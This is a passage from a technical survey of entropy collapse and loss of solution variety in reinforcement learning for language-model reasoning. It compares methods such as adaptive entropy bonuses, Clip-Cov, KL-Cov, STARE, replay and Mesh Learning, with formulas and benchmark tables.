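| 3 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The bonus initially takes effect one step late because its coefficient *c* is still zero when entropy drops below the target. A single increase then raises *c* to 0.005, ten times the value at which a fixed bonus led to an explosion. The rule can use such large values because it switches the bonus off as soon as entropy recovers.

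Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was trained this way with two updates per batch. Its entropy mostly stayed above 0.2 nats, and its accuracy improved steadily to 69.8% on AIME 2024 and 52.3% on AIME 2025. The strictly on-policy run described earlier, which had no entropy bonus, was about as accurate. Adaptive control helped more clearly when it was added to one of the runs with four updates per batch that had collapsed. It prevented the collapse and raised test accuracy, but entropy remained unstable. He and colleagues suspect that the bonus was raising the probability of many unintended tokens, and they advise against using the method with that many updates.

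A constant entropy target also keeps the policy equally uncertain at the end of training, when more certainty might do no harm. Entrocraft, a 2026 method, instead follows an entropy curve that the trainer prescribes. The schedules that Chen and colleagues built from clipping limits have a similar aim.

### Restricting the bonus to plausible choices

Another way to reduce wasted exploration is to leave nonsense tokens out of the entropy bonus. SIREN, a method from Jiang and colleagues, calculates entropy only over the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability, and keeps only the positions in each response where this entropy is highest. It penalises the squared distance between the resulting entropy and its value at the start of training, rather than maximising entropy, so it penalises a rise from that value as much as an equal fall.

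The SIREN experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1% with SIREN, 44.2% without an entropy bonus and 44.5% with an ordinary one. The gain was larger under majority voting, which takes the most common answer among several samples. There, SIREN reached 54.6%, compared with 48.7% without a bonus and 49.2% with an ordinary one.

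Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, object that a hard cutoff discards useful gradient from the excluded positions. Their method, Position-Aware Entropy Calibration, gives every position a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the score

$$s=\frac{H'}{\ln n}+\beta\,\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

where *n* is the number of likely tokens kept, *H′* is the entropy over them, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two highest probabilities. The first term measures how close the choice is to an even one, and the second how close the runner-up is to the favourite. With the recommended β of 0.3, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.469 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.53, and an even split scores 1.3. A smooth curve centred on the 80th percentile of scores in the response turns the score into a weight.

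PAEC adds a bonus for weighted entropy and a penalty if that entropy falls below a set fraction of its initial level. The optimiser treats the entropy weights as constants, so training cannot raise the bonus by adjusting them.

After 720 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PAEC averaged 41.6% under majority voting on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for GRPO and 37.0% for an ordinary entropy bonus. AER, an adaptive bonus that also accounts for each problem's difficulty, came second with 38.7%. Average accuracy per sample was much closer, at 32.7% for PAEC, 32.4% for AER and 30.3% for GRPO.

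Both parts of PAEC seem to contribute. Majority-vote accuracy fell to 38.8% without the penalty and to 38.3% without the position weights. Centring the weights on the 30th percentile instead of the 80th gives most positions substantial weight, and accuracy was then 36.6%, about the same as with the ordinary bonus, as expected. However, Yang and colleagues report these variations on the same benchmarks as their main result, so the recommended settings may be partly fitted to those benchmarks. PAEC's lead over AER is three of the 90 AIME problems and 24 of the 500 MATH500 problems.

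### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Bonuses add pressure towards higher entropy. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods of Cui and colleagues, instead weaken the updates that lower it. Both assign each sampled token a covariance, its log-probability relative to the batch average multiplied by its advantage relative to the batch average:

$$\text{Cov}(y_i)=\Big(\ln\pi(y_i)-\overline{\ln\pi}\Big)\Big(A_i-\overline{A}\Big)$$

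The two methods then differ in what they select and what they do with it, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out in formulas:

- Clip-Cov finds all tokens whose covariance lies between a lower and an upper limit, picks some of them at random, and removes their gradient. The number picked is a fixed share *r* of all tokens in the batch.
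- KL-Cov ranks all tokens by covariance and takes the top share *k*. These tokens keep their gradient but also get a KL penalty, which holds them close to the policy that generated the responses.

With *r* = 0.0002, Clip-Cov removes the gradient of about 800 tokens in a batch of four million.

The formula tends to select rare tokens in wrong answers. Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability close to 1 is then only 0.3 above the average, so even the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, 2.65, gives it a covariance of 0.79. A token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58 has a covariance of (−4.61 + 0.3) × (−0.58) = 2.5. With a lower limit of 1, Clip-Cov would therefore mostly prevent updates that make rare tokens in wrong answers even less likely. Yu and colleagues likewise found that high covariance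 is much more concentrated in failed responses.

Cui and colleagues list their results in *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training software verl. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% | 16.2% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% | 22.3% |
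| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% | 22.7% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% | 30.8% |

KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times its plateau under GRPO, and responses kept getting longer. The gains were much larger for the 32B model. On AIME 2024, though, Clip-Higher achieved nearly all of the 32B model's 15-point gain without selecting tokens by covariance. KL-Cov was clearly better than Clip-Higher on AIME 2025 and on MATH-500, where it scored 84.6% and Clip-Higher scored 77.2%.

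Clip-Cov has also worked outside mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes using it on an agent after several other remedies had failed to control entropy. With *r* = 0.0002 and covariance limits of 1 and 5, entropy oscillated at first, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. Accuracy on questions that need a single search step improved as entropy declined. According to the guide, a later software default uses *r* = 0.001 and a lower limit of 0.6, so two runs labelled Clip-Cov may behave differently.

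### Reweighting rewarded tokens

Jin and colleagues found that entropy stayed high when they trained only on negative advantages and collapsed when they trained only on positive ones. Positive-Advantage Reweighting uses this difference to control entropy, multiplying the loss of every token with positive advantage by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the entropy-guided version, λ starts at 0, rises by 0.05 after each step on which entropy is above 0.2 nats, and falls by 0.05 after each step on which it is below. A policy that starts at 0.366 nats therefore trains at first only on tokens with negative advantage, and λ reaches 1 after 20 steps unless entropy drops below the target before then.

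Two other versions change λ on a fixed schedule. One raises it in equal steps from the first epoch to the last. The other holds it at 0 for half of training and then raises it gradually to 1. Entropy rose and then fell in both, so scheduling λ is another way to shape the entropy curve, though it doesn't set the exact entropy level.

| Method (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four updates per batch) | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, avg@64 | Mathematics, pass@64 |
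|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Reweighting, raised with each pass | 0.052 | 45.1% | 72.1% |
| Reweighting, raised in second half | 0.330 | 44.9% | 72.0% |

The method controls entropy well, but its effect on average accuracy is small enough to be noise. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the entropy-guided version held entropy at about 0.19 nats and averaged 21.6% accuracy, compared with 21.4% for GRPO.

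Jin and colleagues point out that QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, was trained with a similar control, which drops responses with negative advantage at times that depend on the policy's entropy.

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reweights a much smaller set of tokens. Its analysis starts from the four cases described earlier, in which rewarding a rare token raises entropy and rewarding a common one lowers it. Because these effects almost cancel, a modest change in the weight of rewarded rare tokens should be enough to reverse the fall in entropy.

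In the two-token example, suppose a response that uses the likely token (probability 0.9) is correct 51% of the time and one that uses the unlikely token is correct 41% of the time. The overall pass rate is then 50%, so advantages are +1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones. Summed over the four cases, the net entropy change is −0.0071 per unit of step size. Rewarded rare tokens contribute +0.0146 to this sum, so raising their weight from 1 to 1.49 would bring the net change to zero. Luo and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the necessary weight gets closer to 1 as responses get longer, because any single token is then less predictive of whether the answer will be right.

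STARE ranks tokens by their probability when sampled, separately for positive and negative advantages. When the batch's entropy is below a target, it gives more weight to the least probable rewarded tokens and, in one version, less weight to the least probable penalised ones. When entropy reaches the target, training reverts to ordinary GRPO. Finding the exact cutoff at each position would require the full next-token distribution, so STARE selects a fixed percentage of each batch. Like batch-wide covariance, this selection ignores how uncertain the policy was at each position.

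Luo and colleagues report that STARE trained stably for more than 5,000 steps on 7B models and more than 1,500 steps on 14B and 32B models, with entropy inside the target range. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it was 4 to 8 points more accurate on average than DAPO and other baselines. The tests covered short and long reasoning and multi-turn tool use.

### Changing the advantage

*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, giving tokens at uncertain positions more credit. The optimiser treats this term as a constant, so unlike an entropy bonus, it produces no gradient that rewards the policy for being uncertain.

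When Jin and colleagues tested the method, entropy fell to 0.0167 nats, slightly lower than under GRPO. The cancellation result from the covariance section helps explain this. If the added term depends only on the position, every token the policy might sample there gets the same extra advantage, so the expected effect on entropy is zero to first order. Such a term strengthens learning at positions where the reasoning could branch, but does not stop the policy from settling on one branch.

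To raise entropy, a change to the advantage must treat likely and unlikely tokens differently. Subtracting β ln *p* from each token's advantage, for example, gives rarer tokens more credit. Under the natural gradient, this change lowers the covariance by β times the variance of ln *p*. In the two-token example with the likely token correct, the covariance is 0.198 and the variance is 0.434, so β = 0.46 would stop entropy from falling.

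*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, by Petrenko and colleagues, introduces REPO, which also regulates entropy by modifying the advantage. A companion method, ADAPO, adapts the clipping limits during training instead of fixing them in advance as Clip-Higher does.

The same researchers trace part of entropy collapse to numerical precision, or how finely the software rounds numbers. Rounding could affect entropy through clipping. If the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.0100 and the training software gives it 0.0122, the ratio is already 1.22 before any update, and the upper clipping limit blocks the token's increase even in nominally on-policy training. Rare tokens are the most exposed because clipping mostly affects them anyway. Two runs with the same algorithm and settings could differ in entropy because of their number formats, which makes comparisons between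 papers less reliable.

### Using temperature as a control

*SCOPE-RL* (2025) controls entropy through the sampling temperature. It proves that when entropy is collapsing, raising the temperature adds an entropy-increasing component to the update. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) states that in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, training on samples drawn at a temperature above 1 raises entropy in relative terms, while a temperature below 1 lowers it.

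In the two-token example, rewarding the likely token changes entropy by −0.040 and rewarding the unlikely one changes it by +0.356. These effects cancel on average at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the policy samples the tokens 75% and 25% of the time, so the expected change in entropy is 0.75 × (−0.040) + 0.25 × 0.356 = +0.059. At a temperature of 0.5, the expected change is −0.035.

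The method therefore reinforces tokens that are already plausible under the policy, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus spreads probability across the whole vocabulary. The signs in the example reverse if the sampled responses are penalised, so the effect depends on applying the temperature to rewarded responses.

### Settings and cost

| Method | What it changes | Main settings | Extra calculation |
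|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | Every position, whole vocabulary | Coefficient | Gradient of full entropy |
| Adaptive bonus | Same, when entropy is at or below target | Target, step size | Same |
| PAEC | Likely tokens at uncertain positions | Eight, including two coefficients and an entropy floor | Sorting and entropy at every position |
| Clip-Cov | Random share of high-covariance tokens | Share, two limits | Covariance of sampled tokens |
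| KL-Cov | Top share by covariance | Share, penalty weight | Covariance and ranking |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | All rewarded tokens | Target, step size | Average entropy |
| STARE | Rarest sampled tokens | Share, one or two weights, target | Ranking and average entropy |

Methods that work on sampled tokens add the least computation, because GRPO already calculates those tokens' log-probabilities and advantages. An entropy bonus needs the gradient of the entropy over the whole distribution, which requires extra memory when the vocabulary is large. But generation usually takes up most of the training time. For the 32B Skywork model it took 72%, compared with 9% for policy updates, so the number of runs needed to find good settings probably matters more than the computation in each update.

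Methods with an entropy target are easier to transfer in one respect, because they adjust automatically when the data or the model changes. The target itself must still be chosen, and that choice made a difference of about two points in Jin and colleagues' runs with the adaptive bonus.

### Whether the gains recur in other tests

Outside researchers have tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov the most. The table shows the change in average mathematics accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the plain baseline in each set of experiments.

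| Tested by | Model | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (inventors) | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Cui and colleagues (inventors) | Qwen2.5-32B | +4.5 | +6.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | +3.3 | −1.1 |
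| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.1 | +4.0 |

The five outside results average +0.1 points for Clip-Cov and +0.6 for KL-Cov, well below what the inventors found. The Clip-Cov figure for Yu and colleagues' 7B model comes from a checkpoint saved before that run collapsed. Some of the outside tests may understate the methods, because Jin, Jiang, Yang and their respective colleagues were each proposing an alternative and had less reason to tune Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. None of the outside tests used a model above 7B, so the large gain at 32B has not been independently tested.

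The benefit is clearer with repeated sampling. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, Clip-Cov raised average pass@64 in mathematics from 71.3% to 75.8%, the highest of their GRPO variants on the full dataset, and KL-Cov raised it to 74.4%. Which tokens are selected also seems to matter more for pass@64 than for average accuracy. Removing the gradient of randomly chosen positive-advantage tokens nearly matched Clip-Cov on average accuracy (44.9% against 45.0%) but reached only 73.1% on pass@64.

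Other methods have been tested less by outside researchers. Adding an entropy term to the advantage scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO in Jin and colleagues' test and 0.7 points lower than Dr. GRPO in Jiang and colleagues'. An ordinary entropy bonus gained 0.3 points in Jiang and colleagues' test and 0.8 in Yang and colleagues'. For SIREN, PAEC, STARE and Positive-Advantage Reweighting, all the results above come from the researchers who proposed them.

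The value of higher entropy also depends on the task. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, it helped more on AppWorld, where the model writes code, than on AIME. But in Jin and colleagues' runs, which trained only on mathematics, the methods that preserved entropy did worse on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Clip-Cov scored 7.9%, KL-Cov 7.6% and entropy-guided reweighting 6.9%, against 12.4% for plain GRPO. Adding an entropy term to the advantage, which left entropy near zero, scored 11.8%. Preserving entropy may therefore help with code when the model trains on coding tasks and must discover new solutions, but hurt when programming is used only to test transfer from other training.

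Many of these comparisons also use a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues tested the control methods with four updates per batch. On the Qwen model, plain GRPO with one update per batch matched KL-Cov on pass@64 and beat every version of reweighting. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain GRPO with one update had an average mathematics accuracy 4.4 points higher than entropy-guided reweighting with four. If a trainer can generate fresh responses for every update, making one update per batch is a simpler first remedy than any of these methods.

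## Loss of variety among correct solutions

Correct solutions to a problem can differ in wording or in strategy. Two solutions that factor a quadratic share a strategy even if they are worded differently, while a solution that completes the square uses a different strategy. Training can make a model lose its variety of strategies but still vary its wording, in which case token entropy barely changes.

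The entropy of a whole response is the uncertainty about its strategy plus the average uncertainty about its wording once the strategy is fixed. An even choice between two strategies contributes 0.693 nats. At 0.3 nats per token, a 500-token response has 150 nats. If the policy drops one strategy and nothing else changes, entropy per token falls by about 0.0014 nats, less than half a percent. A slight increase in the variety of wording would more than offset that drop.

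### How one solution pulls ahead

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and the policy produces each with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. A group of eight responses contains 2.4 of each correct solution on average, but suppose one group happens to contain four As, one B and three wrong answers. GRPO gives each of the five correct responses an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Because the update sums over responses, A's logit rises four times as much as B's. The table uses a step size of 1, far larger than in practice, to make the effect visible.

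| Answer | Probability before | Times sampled | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 4 | +0.387 | 0.434 |
| B | 0.300 | 1 | +0.097 | 0.324 |
| Wrong | 0.400 | 3 | −0.484 | 0.242 |

The next group will contain a third more As than Bs on average, so the expected update toward A will be a third larger than the one toward B. A later group may contain more Bs, but it is now more likely to contain more As.

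Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the average trend for a policy that follows the exact gradient:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A\,a_A-p_B\,a_B$$

Here *a* is the advantage of each solution. When the advantages are equal and positive, the more likely solution's lead grows, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that it grows exponentially. In the example, though, the advantage before normalisation equals the share of wrong answers, which shrinks as the policy learns. The lead therefore grows more slowly, and a policy that quickly masters a problem may keep both solutions for a long time.

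Researchers disagree about the cause. Sinha and colleagues blame the objective of maximising expected reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL, which policy-gradient methods implicitly minimise and which favours a single peak. But d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that a right-or-wrong reward is the same for every correct solution. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B gets as much reward as one that only produces A. The concentration must then come from how the optimiser reaches a high reward, and in the equation it comes from the factor *p*. The natural gradient cancels that factor, so it would keep the expected ratio of A to B the same.

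Sinha and colleagues remove the factor by dividing each reward by the solution's frequency in the group. In the group above, each A would earn 2 and the single B would earn 8. The group average is 2, so only B gains probability. The method needs a way to recognise when two responses are the same solution, which a checker that reads only the final answer can't do.

### The single-option theorem

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that this process ends with a single survivor. Their setting has *K* correct options with reward 1 and one wrong option with reward 0. At each step the policy samples options and applies REINFORCE or GRPO without a KL term. If the step size is small enough, then with probability 1

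$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \max_{i\le K}\ p_i^{(t)}=1$$

The proof first shows that the wrong option's probability goes to zero. After that, options with larger logits have larger expected increases, while random sampling keeps breaking ties. The odds against the leading option therefore shrink on average at every step and converge to zero.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions: the policy picks a single option instead of generating text, each option has its own logit, and all correct options earn exactly the same reward. It describes the limit of infinitely long training and gives no rate of convergence. Under GRPO, convergence could be very slow, because groups with only correct responses don't change the policy. The surviving option is always correct, so the theorem implies a loss of variety with no loss of accuracy.

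Dang and colleagues show, however, that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the initial policy converges, the correct options keep their initial proportions, so the penalty preserves existing variety without adding any. For example, if the policy initially chose two correct options with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the first is still three times as likely as the second after training.

### Pass@k before and after training

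Most evidence from real models comes from pass@k, which measures variety only indirectly. Dropping one of two correct solutions to a problem does not lower pass@k on that problem. Pass@k falls when the policy also loses approaches that were its only way to solve other problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. For mathematics, it compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. It tested each pair on six benchmarks, using the same prompt without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

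The trained models were better at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already been fine-tuned. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that RLVR makes these solutions more likely without adding new ones.

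At large *k*, a model can succeed by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case for the base model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution must pass every unit test. The base models' successes are therefore hard to dismiss as luck, though the AIME sample is tiny.

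The other main objection is that the training was too short and the data too narrow to produce new abilities. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and training only on those does little to preserve unusual methods. DAPO-32B was trained on harder problems and its base model still overtook it, which weakens the objection. But Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training or multi-turn tasks might give a different result.

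Later results are mixed. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K for two epochs. GRPO finished below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. This experiment repeats the narrow setting. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for one epoch on DeepScaleR, a harder dataset. GRPO again lowered pass@16 and pass@32 on MATH-500 while raising pass@1, although such losses were less common than after training on GSM8K.

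One study compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which add random noise to the parameters, score the resulting models and move towards the better ones. With a similar amount of computation, evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 in both settings, though they raised pass@1 less than GRPO did. Rewards from a checker therefore don't have to reduce coverage, which also depends on the update method.

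In tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, training with Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four of six mathematics benchmarks and raised it slightly on the other two. The largest drop was on AMC23, from 87.5% to 76.7%. With MaxRL, an objective that gives correct responses more weight when they are rare, pass@32 on AMC23 was 85.0%. In the runs by Jin and colleagues described earlier, pass@64 on AIME 2024 rose by one problem.

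*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the new approaches come from the teacher, the gains are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can retain added abilities than that it can discover them.

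### Counting distinct correct solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety directly with ModeBench, a set of problems for which a program both checks an answer and identifies which solution it is. In graph colouring, each valid colouring counts as a solution. In a task that asks for a target number from given numbers, each arithmetic route counts, and reordering a sum makes no difference. The other tasks involve short Python functions, steps in solving an equation, and choosing ingredients for a snack.

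Their measure is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

where *q<sub>c</sub>* is the share of correct responses that use solution *c*. PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. An even split between two solutions gives 0.5, a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.18, and a single solution gives zero. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, PCMD does not rise just because more responses are correct.

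Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B were trained for eight passes over 384 problems per task, with five random seeds. For the 3B model, PCMD fell in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training objective. Before training, the 3B model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

Commercial models show the same concentration. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem included only 1.16 different colourings on average. We can't tell how much of this concentration came from RLVR without comparing the model with a version from before reinforcement learning.

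ModeBench asks for answers without written reasoning, and the trained models are small. It shows that RLVR can concentrate a policy on one of several correct answers, but it is weaker evidence about long mathematical arguments, where a model can change approach midway.

### Replay and a KL penalty

To preserve solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the policy finds, up to 16 per problem. Training also raises the probability of these stored examples, giving each the same weight however often the policy finds that solution. This helps rare solutions, which ordinary on-policy updates seldom reinforce because a solution with probability 0.01 is absent from 85% of groups of 16 samples.

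Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised average pass@8 by 34 points for the 0.5B model and 28 points for the 3B model, and raised average PCMD by 0.29 and 0.13, respectively. Part of the accuracy gain is due to a weak baseline. In the 0.5B Python runs, only 1.5% of Dr. GRPO's groups contained both correct and wrong responses, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Replay still had higher PCMD and pass@8 than tuned baselines on the two tasks compared.

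Some of the benefit of replay also comes from something other than variety. In ordinary mathematics, where only the final answer is checked, the store holds one solution per problem. Replay still raised Dr. GRPO's pass@32 on AMC23 from 76.7% to 85.0%, presumably by training the policy again on rare successes. A cleaner test of variety compares weighting stored solutions equally with weighting them by how often the policy finds each one. For the 0.5B model, equal weights gave 0.32 more distinct solutions per eight responses, with no detectable change in accuracy.

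They also trained the 0.5B model with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty towards the initial policy, at six strengths from β = 0.001 to 0.3. Averaged over the three tasks with enough data, stronger penalties kept more variety but lowered pass@8, and replay was more accurate at the same level of variety. The tasks differed widely:

| Task | KL penalty, β = 0.3: PCMD | KL penalty, β = 0.3: pass@8 | Replay: PCMD | Replay: pass@8 |
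|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients | 0.931 | 82.5% | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| Solving equations | 0.099 | 20.7% | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The initial policy already had a PCMD of 0.91 on the ingredient task, so staying close to it preserved a great deal of variety. On equations, the initial policy had little variety to preserve, and the penalty mostly prevented learning. On graph colouring, no tested penalty strength matched replay. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' result for KL penalties.

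### Lost strategies and late collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that when a model loses solution strategies, its accuracy eventually collapses too. They saw accuracy improve and then drop abruptly in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of tokens. Adding a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO did not prevent the drop.

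One method defines a strategy by how responses affect each other in training. It takes the gradient of each response's log-probability, and the dot product of two gradients measures how much reinforcing one response raises the log-probability of the other. Two responses share a strategy if they reinforce each other and have similar effects on all other responses. On MATH-500, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

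Their explanation combines two theorems. The first states that as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per problem with high probability. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies:

$$|S|\ \ge\ C\,m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

*N* is the number of test problems, *P* is accuracy, and *m* is the smallest number of strategies per problem before training. *C* is an unspecified constant, and γ is an upper limit on how often a response to one problem gives the answer to another. Training reduces the number of strategies until it falls below this minimum, and accuracy then collapses.

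The second step is weaker. A policy that gives one correct solution to every problem has perfect accuracy, as in the theorem by Dang and colleagues, and the bound does not clearly rule this out. With *C* = 1, γ = 0, four strategies per problem, thirty problems and 50% accuracy, the minimum is 22 strategies, while a policy with one strategy per problem can have thirty. Concentration therefore harms accuracy only when combined with some other effect, such as the policy using the same method on problems where it fails.

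According to a third theorem, a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent concentration on one strategy if it earns enough more reward than the others. At the optimum, a reward gap of Δ between two strategies multiplies the initial odds of the better one relative to the other by *e*<sup>Δ/β</sup>, so with β = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 multiplies them by 148. This is compatible with Dang and colleagues' result, which assumes no reward gap.

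As a warning signal, Huang and colleagues propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\lVert\sum_i v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of response *i*'s log-probability with respect to the logits. The index is about 1 when the responses in a group are unrelated and equals the group size when their gradients are identical. In a GRPO run it passed the alarm level of 1.013 early in training, then surged before accuracy collapsed. The early crossing gives little idea of when the collapse will come, and degenerate, repetitive text could also make gradients alike.

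Their remedy, Mesh Learning, trains the policy on several strategies for each problem. Before training, a stronger model writes four short strategy descriptions per problem, and the policy generates a separate group of responses from each. A balancing term then compares how much the log-probability of correct responses has grown under each strategy since training began. If it has grown by 2 nats under one strategy and not at all under the other three, a softmax over these gains gives 0.71 for the first and about 0.10 for each of the others. The term pushes all four values towards 0.25, which slows growth under the first strategy and encourages it under the others. The term adds no penalty when growth is equal under all four. At test time, the policy proposes its own strategy.

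| Method (Qwen3-4B, avg@4) | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with strategy descriptions only | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% |
| DAPO | 43.3% | 40.8% | 84.3% | 44.5% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

The second row shows that the descriptions alone don't explain the gain. The lead on AIME 2026 is four problems out of thirty, but Mesh Learning also beat every baseline on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 128 attempts per problem, its lead on Qwen3-4B grew to about 30 points on both AIME tests, as one would expect if Mesh Learning preserves variety.

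The second theorem does not apply to GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because there are only four possible answers and many problems share the same one. Concentration therefore need not cause a collapse on this test. Yet the largest gain on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 11.5 points, was on GPQA, so Mesh Learning probably helps in other ways besides preventing collapse.

### Entropy among correct responses only

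Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, change the entropy measure itself. Their effective entropy uses the checker as a mask, so that wrong responses count for nothing:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_o r(o)\,\pi(o)\ln\pi(o)$$

where *r*(*o*) is 1 if response *o* is correct and 0 otherwise. This prevents varied nonsense from raising the figure, but it still mixes accuracy with variety. If correct responses average 100 nats of negative log-probability, effective entropy is 50 nats at a pass rate of 50% and 80 nats at 80%, with no new strategy. It also counts variety of wording. The decomposition by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, keeps the pass rate separate from the entropy within correct responses.

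The VEPO training method adds effective entropy to the GRPO objective as a bonus. Each correct response gets an extra push proportional to −ln π − 1, where π is the response's probability, so less probable correct responses get a larger push. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, so the bonus also favours long solutions.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, VEPO averaged 61.1% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, against 58.9% for GRPO and 59.2% for an ordinary entropy bonus. Pass@32 was 78.5%, 77.2% and 76.9%, respectively. The accuracy gain over GRPO recurred in three pairs of runs with different seeds.

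Fu and colleagues measured variety of strategy separately, on 441 MATH-500 problems that both the GRPO and VEPO models solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. For each problem, they took eight correct solutions from each model, removed the final answers and grouped the remaining text by similarity, using a threshold set from human judgements. VEPO's solutions fell into 2.68 groups per problem and GRPO's into 2.31, a difference too consistent across problems to be chance. GRPO's eight solutions still used more than two strategies on average after training, so that model was far from the outcome in the theorem, where only one correct solution survives.

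### One template for every input

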